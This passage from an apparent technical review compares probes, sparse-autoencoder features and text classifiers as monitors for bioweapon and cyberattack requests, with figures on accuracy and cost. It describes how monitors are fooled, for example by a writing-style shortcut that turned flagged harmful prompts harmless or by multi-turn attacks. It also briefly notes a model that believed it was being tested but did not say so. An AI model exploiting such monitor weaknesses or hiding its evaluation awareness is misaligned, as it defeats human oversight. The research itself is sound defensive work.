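The most useful result came from reading the classifier's weights, which showed that it had learned to treat a style of writing as a sign of safety. One feature had a large weight towards "harmless" but responded to a style that had nothing to do with whether a request was dangerous. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

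When the team removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on those three sets and hardly changed on the human-written one. So the test sets shared the flaw in the training data, and some of the classifier's good scores on them came from the shortcut. A developer who tested only on synthetic prompts would have seen only the inflated scores.

The team then checked whether the style could mislead the classifiers. They made 900 altered versions of 300 harmful prompts that both classifiers had confidently flagged. Both classifiers rated almost all the altered versions harmless. When the team instead looked for a weakness in the largest weights of the raw-activation classifier, the one they found misled the classifiers far less.

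The raw-activation classifier had therefore learned the same shortcut, but no one could have seen this by reading its weights. Developers thus have good reason to build a feature-based classifier even if they never deploy it. They can train it on the same data, read its weights to find shortcuts, fix the data and retrain the raw-activation classifier.

Similarly, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team were training probes to detect harmful intent when they noticed that one of their best features seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful half of their data consisted of instructions, so every question was in the harmless half. They doubted they would have caught this with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data by hand.

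Finding such flaws in a dataset may not require features, though. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a similar one in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A punctuation feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It scored highest on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. A feature-based classifier still has the advantage of breaking its decision into separate reasons, while this method gives one overall impression of what the probe responds to.

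### Larger tests favoured raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of detection methods. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, and tested whether adding feature-based probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, once with feature-based probes among the options and once without. Most of the tests used Google's Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters.

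With up to 1,024 training examples, a feature-based probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including such probes among the candidates slightly lowered average test performance. Features gave no meaningful gain when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, although the team had expected them to help in these conditions. Feature-based probes also performed worse than probes on raw activations when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

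These probes used only the last token, which put features at a disadvantage, given how much max pooling had helped in the Anthropic study. So the team tried max pooling on 60 of the datasets. Feature-based probes had beaten the ordinary methods only 2.2% of the time when both used the last token, and max pooling raised that to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods still used only the last token. When the team added attention probes to the ordinary methods, which let them learn which tokens to weigh most, the win rate for features fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from using the whole text rather than from features.

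The Anthropic result may have a similar explanation. Its raw-activation baselines used either the last token or max pooling, and max pooling works poorly on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Their bioweapons prompts may also be one of the rare datasets on which features outperform raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have the prompts.

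A linear probe on raw activations outperformed classifiers built on interpretable features on unfamiliar prompts in a test by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had chosen a task on which they expected features to do better. They reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would have less room to learn shortcuts and so would generalize better. They trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, and a classifier that used a single feature could not fit even the training data. Further training of the sparse autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap.

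Part of the reason is that the sparse autoencoder loses information. The team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations x̂ and compared them with probes on the originals. Reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so tests on familiar data alone would hardly have shown the loss.

The comparison was somewhat biased against features, because the team had used them to clean the data before training the linear probe. An AUROC of 0.999 is also weak evidence about detecting dual-use biology requests, because the harmful prompts came from public collections of plainly harmful requests.

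The team was no longer sure that even a perfect dictionary of features would have worked better than raw activations, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. That doubt seems stronger for biology, where developers set the border between permitted and forbidden virology by policy. If a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, nothing in its training would lead it to devote a feature to that border, but a probe can learn it from labelled examples.

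Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 but kept sparse autoencoders as a tool. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the DeepMind team's wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical safety problems directly.

### Where features did better

Tillman and Mossing got better results with features. They tested probes on GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled features beat raw activations on most of these tasks. The exception was sentiment, where the last token seems to hold most of the evidence and the other tokens mainly add noise. But the raw-activation probes used only the last token in the main comparison, and the study didn't include an attention probe, a baseline that sharply reduced the win rate for features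 in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

Tillman and Mossing also tested four distribution shifts, from English to other languages or from one conversation format to another. Features generalised worse than raw activations in two of them. The best method overall was a probe on raw activations with a question added after the text, much like the suffix probe that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested on bioweapons prompts. It needed the fewest labelled examples and did at least as well as an ordinary probe in all four shift tests. Adding features did not improve it substantially, so a developer with enough compute for the added question has little reason to build a dictionary as well.

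The strongest case for features comes from outside biology. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that finds personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. Privacy rules kept the team from training on real messages, so it used synthetic ones, much as developers do when they train monitors for biological weapons requests. Rakuten deployed the feature-based probes, which lost less accuracy on real messages than the other probes did and also beat attention probes.

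Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a stake in this result. The advantage also disappeared on English-only data, and a small text classifier matched the feature-based probes on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire suggested that its dictionary may have helped because it was unusually small, with eight features for every activation rather than the more common 32. A large dictionary tends to split one concept into many narrow features, and a classifier trained on limited data may learn only some of them. The probes also labeled individual words, which is quite different from judging a whole request. It is unclear which of these differences matters, but the result is a reason to test features on human-written biology prompts again, with a smaller dictionary and an attention probe for comparison.

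### Can people trust the descriptions?

A readable classifier is useful only if its features mean what their descriptions say. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified texts about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who relied on that description would have misunderstood what the classifier detected. A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders may not find the right features in the first place. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

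The same problem appeared in biology in May 2026, in a small study that an independent researcher built over a hackathon weekend. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, asked whether a model's refusals match what happens inside it. The method sorts features into five categories, such as biology content, hazardous vocabulary and refusal, and compares their activity with the kind of reply the model gives:

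D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here f contains the strengths of the five feature categories, s describes the reply, and T maps between the two. D is zero when the features match the reply perfectly and grows as they diverge.

The main set had only 75 prompts, and the feature analysis covered two small Gemma models. In a follow-up with 100 prompts per tier, the "refusal" features were active on 82 benign biology prompts, 76 dual-use prompts and 33 hazardous ones, even though the model was answering the benign prompts. DeLeeuw suggested that these features may detect biology rather than danger. A monitor that blocked requests based on such features would mostly stop students and doctors.

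There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. DeLeeuw chose features by how well they statistically separated the tiers, and many of the top ones responded to general technical and policy vocabulary. D was higher for hazardous prompts than for benign ones in the main test, but the order reversed on a set of prompts with different framing. DeLeeuw also trained a new biology dictionary for one of the models, with only 22 prompts to train it on hazard, and warned that nobody had validated it as a hazard detector. The study is better evidence that a feature's name can mislead than of how these models handle biology.

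### Individual neurons and written descriptions

By late 2026, some researchers were asking whether they needed sparse autoencoders at all. Researchers had adopted them because a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap, gave this view some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They examined what neurons in language models add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

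Even if individual neurons are clean, there could be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

The more relevant test for monitoring is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026). Shone and Dunlap picked neurons using descriptions of what activates them and what they add to the output, with no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. A developer who discovers a new kind of misuse and has no examples of it might use such neurons until there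 is enough data to train a probe.

A newer kind of tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the list of features. The descriptions can include things that the conversation implies but nobody has stated, such as a user's occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

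A description of an activation can combine ideas that no single feature captures, which could help in detecting dual-use requests. But training rewards descriptions for how well they help reconstruct the activation, not for whether they are true, so a fluent description can still be wrong. The team checked its audit findings with independent methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read text may miss it. That matters less for biology requests, where the main danger is the text of the reply. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations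 into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

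## Do probes catch as much as text classifiers?

On fixed test sets, a good probe catches about as many harmful requests as a small or medium-sized text classifier, but usually fewer than the largest ones. A probe and a text classifier together often catch more than either does alone. These tests mostly use attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor being tested, so they measure how well it detects harmful requests, not how well it resists a determined attacker.

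### Why the tests focus on low false positive rates

Because so few requests are harmful, a monitor is only useful at a threshold where it rarely flags harmless ones. Ordinary AUROC barely reflects performance at such thresholds. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, and false positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. A monitor could catch no harmful requests in that range and still have an AUROC of almost 0.99.

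Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC in their 2025 study of bioweapons prompts. It is the average true positive rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. With TPR(f) for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of f,

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) · ∫ TPR(f) / f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

False positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count for half of the score, and rates from 1% to 10% count for the other half. A monitor that catches 30% of harmful requests throughout the lower range and 90% throughout the upper one scores 60%. Random guessing scores about 2%, compared with 50% for ordinary AUROC, so log-space scores tend to look low. The team found the true positive rate at a single false positive rate too noisy to use instead.

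### Prompts about biological weapons

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained all their monitors on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 of these came from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, which the team altered in various ways, including ways the monitors had not seen in training. People had written the other 2,500 while attacking Anthropic's earlier text classifiers, and each of these prompts had drawn a harmful reply. The harmless test prompts included many that merely sound harmful, so false positive rates were probably higher than in ordinary use.

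The text classifiers were fine-tuned models from the same family as the guarded model. One was as large as the guarded model, and the others cost roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run. From best to worst, the log-space AUROC ranking was:

1. the full-size text classifier
2. the 25% classifier, about level with a version of the guarded model that had one retrained layer
3. the 9% classifier
4. the suffix probe and the EMA probe, about level with each other
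5. the 2% classifier
6. the 0.6% classifier
7. the mean probe

The two better probes thus matched a text classifier between 2% and 10% of the guarded model's size. That is a good result for monitors that add so little computation, but a larger text classifier would have caught more, using more computation.

The retrained layer is a compromise between a probe and a text classifier. The team copied the guarded model's final layer and fine-tuned the copy to answer an added question about whether the prompt was harmful. The monitor shares all earlier layers with the guarded model. The team reports in the study's summary that this monitor does slightly better than the 25% classifier, but describes the two as similar in the results section, which is probably the safer reading. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

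These partly retrained models had far higher loss on data like their training data than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance did. A developer who compared monitors only on additional synthetic prompts would probably have rejected them. The team's explanation is that a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, even when little of it is retrained. If so, probes should benefit too, because they also use the larger model's activations.

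The comparison may have favoured the probes. Each language model behind the small classifiers was pretrained on an amount of data proportional to its size, and the team said that pretraining on much more data might have improved the classifiers. The human attackers had also been trying to get past text classifiers trained in a similar way, so their successful prompts may be harder for text classifiers than for probes.

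### Exchanges from human attackers

The 2026 study by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared monitors on whole exchanges, so each could use the reply as well as the prompt. The team tested them on the same set of about 7,000 weapons-related exchanges it had used to test its probe designs. The probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The "small" text classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one came from an internal model about a third of that size. The team set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

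The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than the extra-small classifier's and almost as low as the small one's. This is a clear improvement for probes over the 2025 result. The better training loss and the use of all layers probably account for much of it.

The probe flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did. The team matched the monitors' false positive rates on WildChat, which is largely everyday conversation, so their rates among biologists can still differ considerably. If the team had matched them on science requests instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and missed more attacks. "Nearly as good as Haiku 4.5" therefore slightly overstates how well the probe would work as a biology monitor.

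The reported attack success rates may also be too low for every monitor, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point in the reply, even if some harmful material had already appeared.

### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then combined monitors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their raw scores:

z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂

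The probe and the small text classifier together had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, substantially lower than either one alone. Combining the small and extra-small text classifiers worked only modestly better than the small one alone, even though the extra-small classifier uses far more compute than the probe.

This is probably because the probe and the text classifier miss different attacks. The invented scores below show how this helps. Each monitor flags an attack if it scores the attack above 0.

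| Attack | Text classifier A | Text classifier B | Probe | A and B averaged | A and probe averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Both text classifiers miss only attack 5, so averaging them doesn't help. The probe misses only attack 4, so averaging it with classifier A catches all five attacks.

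The team measured this kind of overlap with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two monitors rank the same n attacks. If d is the difference between an attack's two ranks, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the table, it is 0.8 between the two text classifiers and 0.5 between classifier A and the probe. On the real attacks, too, the probe correlated less with the small text classifier than the two text classifiers did with each other. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference seems to come from their inputs.

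The second monitor has to be good as well as weakly correlated with the first, because a monitor that gave random scores would also have a low correlation with everything else. The probe performed better than the extra-small classifier on its own, which may explain some of its advantage as a partner. The team also chose α for each pair using the test set, which would normally make the results look better than they are. That probably made little difference here, since equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

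Other studies found similar benefits. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model score the conversations their probe was least certain about, then averaged the two scores. This combination did better than the probe alone, even when the language model was a one-billion-parameter Gemma that did worse than the probe. But adding the probe to their best monitor, a prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters, didn't raise its peak performance. A much stronger text classifier may already catch most of what a probe would catch.

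Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades that flagged a prompt only if a low-compute first stage and a full-size text classifier both flagged it. At some thresholds, these cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, because the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged, while clearing few harmful ones. The team warned that this gain might not hold against an attacker who learned to get past the first stage, since the full-size classifier would never check the prompt.

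### When the harmless conversations are also about biology

Separating an attack from everyday chat is much easier than separating it from a biologist's legitimate work. A study by He and colleagues tested both. One of its biology test sets combined the 7,000 attack exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other, Bio-Conv, was a private set of conversations about biology, only some of which broke the rules.

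The team compared its new probe, which averages the eight most suspicious windows, with a fine-tuned text classifier. For the Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, the log-space AUROCs were:

| Test data | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, average of both sets | 82.15% | 82.40% |
| Chemical weapons | 76.33% | 66.39% |
| High-stakes conversations | 66.50% | 74.00% |

On biology, the probes and text classifiers were practically tied. This is a better result for probes than in Anthropic's 2025 study, where even a text classifier a tenth the size of the guarded model outperformed them. However, Llama 3.1 is small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to a much larger model.

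The probe's biology average combines two very different scores: 96.00% when the harmless examples were WildChat conversations and 68.29% on Bio-Conv. The older designs did worse on Bio-Conv, where the best of them scored 53.53% for this Llama model. Kramár and colleagues had selected a rolling-window attention probe for detecting cyberattacks. When He and colleagues trained a version of it for biology, it scored 93.41% on the WildChat set and 19.58% on Bio-Conv.

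Most of this difference would not have shown up in ordinary AUROC. Averaged over the two biology sets, the new probe scored 98.2% and the rolling-window attention probe about 95.8%, a gap of 2.4 points, compared with more than 25 points in log-space AUROC. A developer who tested only against everyday chat, or reported only ordinary AUROC, could easily choose a probe that fails on the conversations where a biology monitor is most needed.

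The probe's lead on chemistry is less certain than it looks. For chemistry, the team used activations from the MLP blocks, which scored about 12 points higher than the residual stream on this Llama model. That gain accounts for most or all of the lead. The team also reports a chemistry average of 81.7% for what seems to be the same probe, presumably because they combined the test sets differently.

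The text classifier was clearly better than the probe on high-stakes conversations. He and colleagues noted that these conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for their conversations about weapons, so a probe designed to find sustained evidence had less text to use. The definition of "high-stakes" was also much looser than the expert-informed rules behind the weapons data.

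### Other evidence from high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues had built those high-stakes datasets for a 2025 comparison. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, which included medical notes, messages about mental health and attempts to get harmful answers. Each test set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes and left out ambiguous cases, which made the task easier than monitoring real traffic.

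The best probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC above 0.91. They outperformed the 1B language models, a prompted Llama 8B, and both prompted and fine-tuned Gemma 12B. A fine-tuned Llama 8B and the larger prompted models did better than the probes.

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The prompted eight-billion-parameter Llama also caught more than the probes at this rate, although its AUROC was lower. The team concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user.

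Model size did not reliably predict how well a text classifier performed. The fine-tuned Gemma did worse than the smaller fine-tuned Llama, perhaps because the team had not tuned its training enough. Results also varied widely between training runs. Whether a probe matches a "medium-sized" classifier therefore depends partly on how well that classifier was trained.

The probes improved a lot with a few labelled conversations from the test setting. Even 32 helped, and with more the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, so it is unclear whether probes benefit more than text classifiers. For biology, this is a good reason to add some real conversations to synthetic training data wherever privacy rules allow.

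### Google DeepMind's test on cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models on requests for help with cyberattacks. Like biology, cybersecurity is dual-use, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. For text classifiers, the researchers used Gemini models that they had prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to detect misuse.

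The main measure was a weighted error rate. Each miss rate had a weight of 5, each false positive rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and each false positive rate on unrelated traffic a weight of 50. The team had first given misses a weight of 1, but changed it because the resulting monitors missed far too many attacks. It published the results for both sets of weights:

| Monitor | Error with final weights | Error with earlier weights |
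|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention probe with MultiMax pooling | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| Rolling attention probe, as selected | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |

In the paper's results, the best probes came close to Flash and Pro and clearly beat Flash Lite. The paper states that the rolling attention probe with MultiMax pooling outperforms all the language models, but its results don't support this. Flash and Pro both had lower errors than the probe with the final weights, and Pro was very slightly ahead even with the earlier weights. The paper's fourth version keeps the same sentence and the same figures for the final weights. The error bars are wide, so the order of the top few monitors could change in another test.

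The order changes between the two columns because the team could adjust the probes to suit the weights by moving their thresholds, but couldn't adjust the prompted Gemini models, which answered only yes or no. With the earlier weights, the selected probe wrongly flagged about 0.2% of short, unrelated requests and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the final weights, it wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. An adjustable threshold is an advantage over a prompted yes-or-no classifier, but a fine-tuned text classifier that gives a score has it too.

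The weighted average also combines quite different results. Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. However, the probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash, perhaps because its training data contained only 41 such attacks. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones produced a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were again wide.

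### Open text classifiers on biology tasks

The text classifiers in Anthropic's studies are strong baselines because the company trained them specifically on weapons content. Many developers would instead start with a free, general-purpose classifier. In August 2026, the biology software company LatchBio tested six of these in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It used 33 biology tasks with hidden biosecurity risks and 40 routine biology research tasks, many of which included genetic sequences or other data files. It ran each classifier three times on each task and took the majority verdict.

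Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the most accurate, at 58% of the tasks. A monitor that never flagged anything would have been right on 55%, because 40 of the 73 tasks were harmless. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats but flagged 55% of the harmless tasks. Nemotron accepted 88% of the harmless tasks but caught only 9% of the threats.

Shieldstral, a new classifier from Mistral, gives a continuous score and accepts a written policy, so LatchBio gave it a policy for detecting biosecurity risks. It still tended to rate routine tasks as more dangerous than threats, with an average score of 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for threats. Its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and changing the threshold could not correct the ranking.

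The classifiers also gave poor reasons for their verdicts. Llama Guard 4 has a category for weapons, including biological ones, but it applied that category 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to threats. It more often labelled the threats as code interpreter misuse, apparently because the tasks contained scripts and data files. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which often mentioned dual-use risk before classifying the request as legitimate. It classified threats as legitimate in 84% of runs. In one case it accepted a concealed threat as ordinary crop research without analysing the design. WildGuard sometimes repeated meaningless text instead of giving a verdict on long genetic sequences.

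The test put these models at a disadvantage. Developers had trained several of them for general safety rather than biology, and LatchBio had to paste whole data files into the prompt. With only 73 tasks, small differences between classifiers mean little. But the overall failure is too large to be explained by sample size, and it shows that any comparison between probes and text classifiers depends heavily on which text classifier a researcher picks. A probe that beat Llama Guard 4 on these tasks could still be much worse than a classifier trained on biology.

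LatchBio did not test any probes. A probe might do better on such tasks, because a model capable enough to carry out the work may encode more information about the sequences than a small classifier does. A probe would also return a score even where WildGuard produced gibberish. But a probe can only use what the guarded model computes, and if the model does not distinguish a disguised construct from an ordinary one, its activations may contain no sign of danger.

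## How much does each kind of monitor cost?

Running a text classifier on every conversation can add about 25% to the guarded model's computation. A probe adds almost nothing, and a cascade that sends only suspicious conversations to a text classifier adds around 1%. These figures don't include the work of training the probe, connecting it to the software that runs the model, and replacing it when the model changes.

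### Why a probe is almost free

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a language model computes activations to write a reply and normally discards them afterwards. A probe reuses these activations, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. A text classifier starts from the words and has to compute its own full set of activations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimated the difference for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For L layers with d activations per token in each, that makes

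operations per token = 2 · L · d

The team assumed that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, which gives about 377,000 operations per token for a monitor that reads those activations. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, so a text classifier built on the four-billion-parameter Gemma needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

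The assumed layer count and width are wrong for that model. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer, so the probe needs about 667,000 operations. The classifier's figure is a little high, because the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists only 3.2 billion parameters for the smaller model outside its image encoder and the table that turns tokens into numbers. With both corrections, the classifier still needs nearly 10,000 times as many operations as the probe. The probe adds roughly 0.001% to the computation of the model it guards.

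Other estimates range from more than 10,000 times cheaper (Kramár and colleagues) to about a million times cheaper (McKenzie and colleagues). The two studies compare different probes with different language models, so the difference between their estimates means little. All such ratios assume that the activations are already available, as McKenzie and colleagues note. This is true for live conversations, but a developer who wants to run a new probe on last month's conversations has to run the guarded model on them again unless someone saved the activations.

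A text classifier also takes up memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes with separate classifiers for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Total memory use was 6.5 to 7.0 GB with probes, close to what the model used alone, and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with separate classifiers. The largest classifier had more than twice as many parameters as the model it guarded, so the difference would be proportionally smaller for a large commercial model.

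### Activation-based monitors that cost more

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that an ordinary probe needs 0.1% as much computation as the model it guards, a suffix probe about 3%, and a retrained final layer 4.25%. The figures for the ordinary probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. The suffix probe and the retrained layer both need the same question added after each prompt, and the proportion of extra computation this takes depends on the prompt's length. A 30-token question would add 3% to a 1,000-token prompt but 30% to a 100-token one.

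Feature-based monitors can need much more computation than linear probes. Computing one feature takes about as much arithmetic as running a linear probe on one layer, and a sparse autoencoder may have hundreds of thousands of features. Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of 512,000 features for GPT-4o. On a model as wide as the larger Gemma, computing that many features would take about 5.5 billion operations per token, more than half of what the four-billion-parameter text classifier uses.

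The encoder also uses memory that could otherwise hold the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. A large encoder can therefore reduce the number or length of conversations that a developer can serve at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) avoided most of this memory use by computing only the features that a classifier uses. Its classifiers used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.5% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 81.7% for classifiers with access to 16,000 features. With 1,000 of the small classifiers running at once, the system kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput.

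This shortcut works when each feature has its own fixed threshold. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the highest values, so it has to compute every feature before selecting which to keep.

### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the low-cost first stage checks everything and the second stage checks only what the first one escalates. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of traffic escalated,

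total cost = C₁ + f · C₂

Suppose a probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model's computation, a text classifier costs 25%, and the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic. Then

total cost = 0.1% + 0.055 × 25% ≈ 1.5%

The developer's overhead is 1.5% instead of 25%. These inputs are illustrative. The 5.5% comes from Anthropic's production system, and the other two come from its earlier research on different models.

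The text classifier still accounts for 93% of the total, so reducing the probe's compute would make little difference, but halving the escalation rate would lower the total to about 0.8%. The formula also treats all conversations as equally long. Long conversations probably set off the probe more often, and they take more compute to check, so the real overhead may be higher.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades in which a first stage screens prompts for the full-size classifier. Using either the EMA probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss in detection. When they limited the cost to less than 5% of the full-size classifier's, the EMA probe was the best first stage.

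### How much of Anthropic's saving came from probes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the extra computation for four successive systems, with the oldest set to 100:

| System | Guarded model | Relative overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 |
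| Probe, then a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier cost more to run than the pair it replaced because it used a larger model to check the reply. Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold saving, compares the newest system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the oldest system, the saving is about 29-fold.

Much of the 40-fold saving came from changes to the text classifiers. Updating the original classifier cut the cost by a factor of three, and putting a smaller one in front of it brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4. Switching to a probe then cut the remaining cost by a factor of eight.

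The cascade formula explains the factor of eight. The small text classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If checking everything with the larger classifier costs 1, this cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe that costs almost nothing to run and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers the total to 0.055, about an eighth as much. Most of the saving came from no longer running a text classifier on all traffic, and the rest from the lower escalation rate. The guarded model changed at the same time, so the probe may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

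Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The overhead was probably higher on Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic tested the system on, because the same text classifier adds a larger percentage to a cheaper model.

The team also reports that, on its fixed set of attacks, a cascade of a probe and a text classifier caught more than the text classifier alone, at one-hundredth of the cost. Since nearly all the cascade's cost comes from the text classifier, this implies an escalation rate of about 1%. At the 5.5% rate in production, the cascade costs about one-eighteenth as much as running the text classifier on everything.

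### Savings in other cascades

Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check prompts sent to the same model. Checking every prompt this way could nearly double the cost. They estimated that a cascade of a probe and Flash cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone. The paper gives inconsistent rates for how often the probe deferred to Flash, about 8% in some places and 3% in another. If every check by Flash costs the same, those rates imply savings of 12-fold and 33-fold, which are still large. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every cost level, even though the team didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

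McKenzie and colleagues found that screening conversations with a probe first reduced compute by a factor of only two to three for the same performance. For example, a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters did about as well checking only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about as it did checking all of them. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so a probe can probably clear a much larger share of conversations there by itself.

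### Getting activations out of a running model

Running a probe takes time to move activations as well as to do arithmetic. For the larger Gemma, the activations from every layer for a prompt of 8,192 tokens take up about 5.5 GB, at two bytes per number. A probe on the same chip as the model can use them there and send out only its scores. But developers run models on software designed to generate text quickly, and that software may not offer an efficient way to attach a probe.

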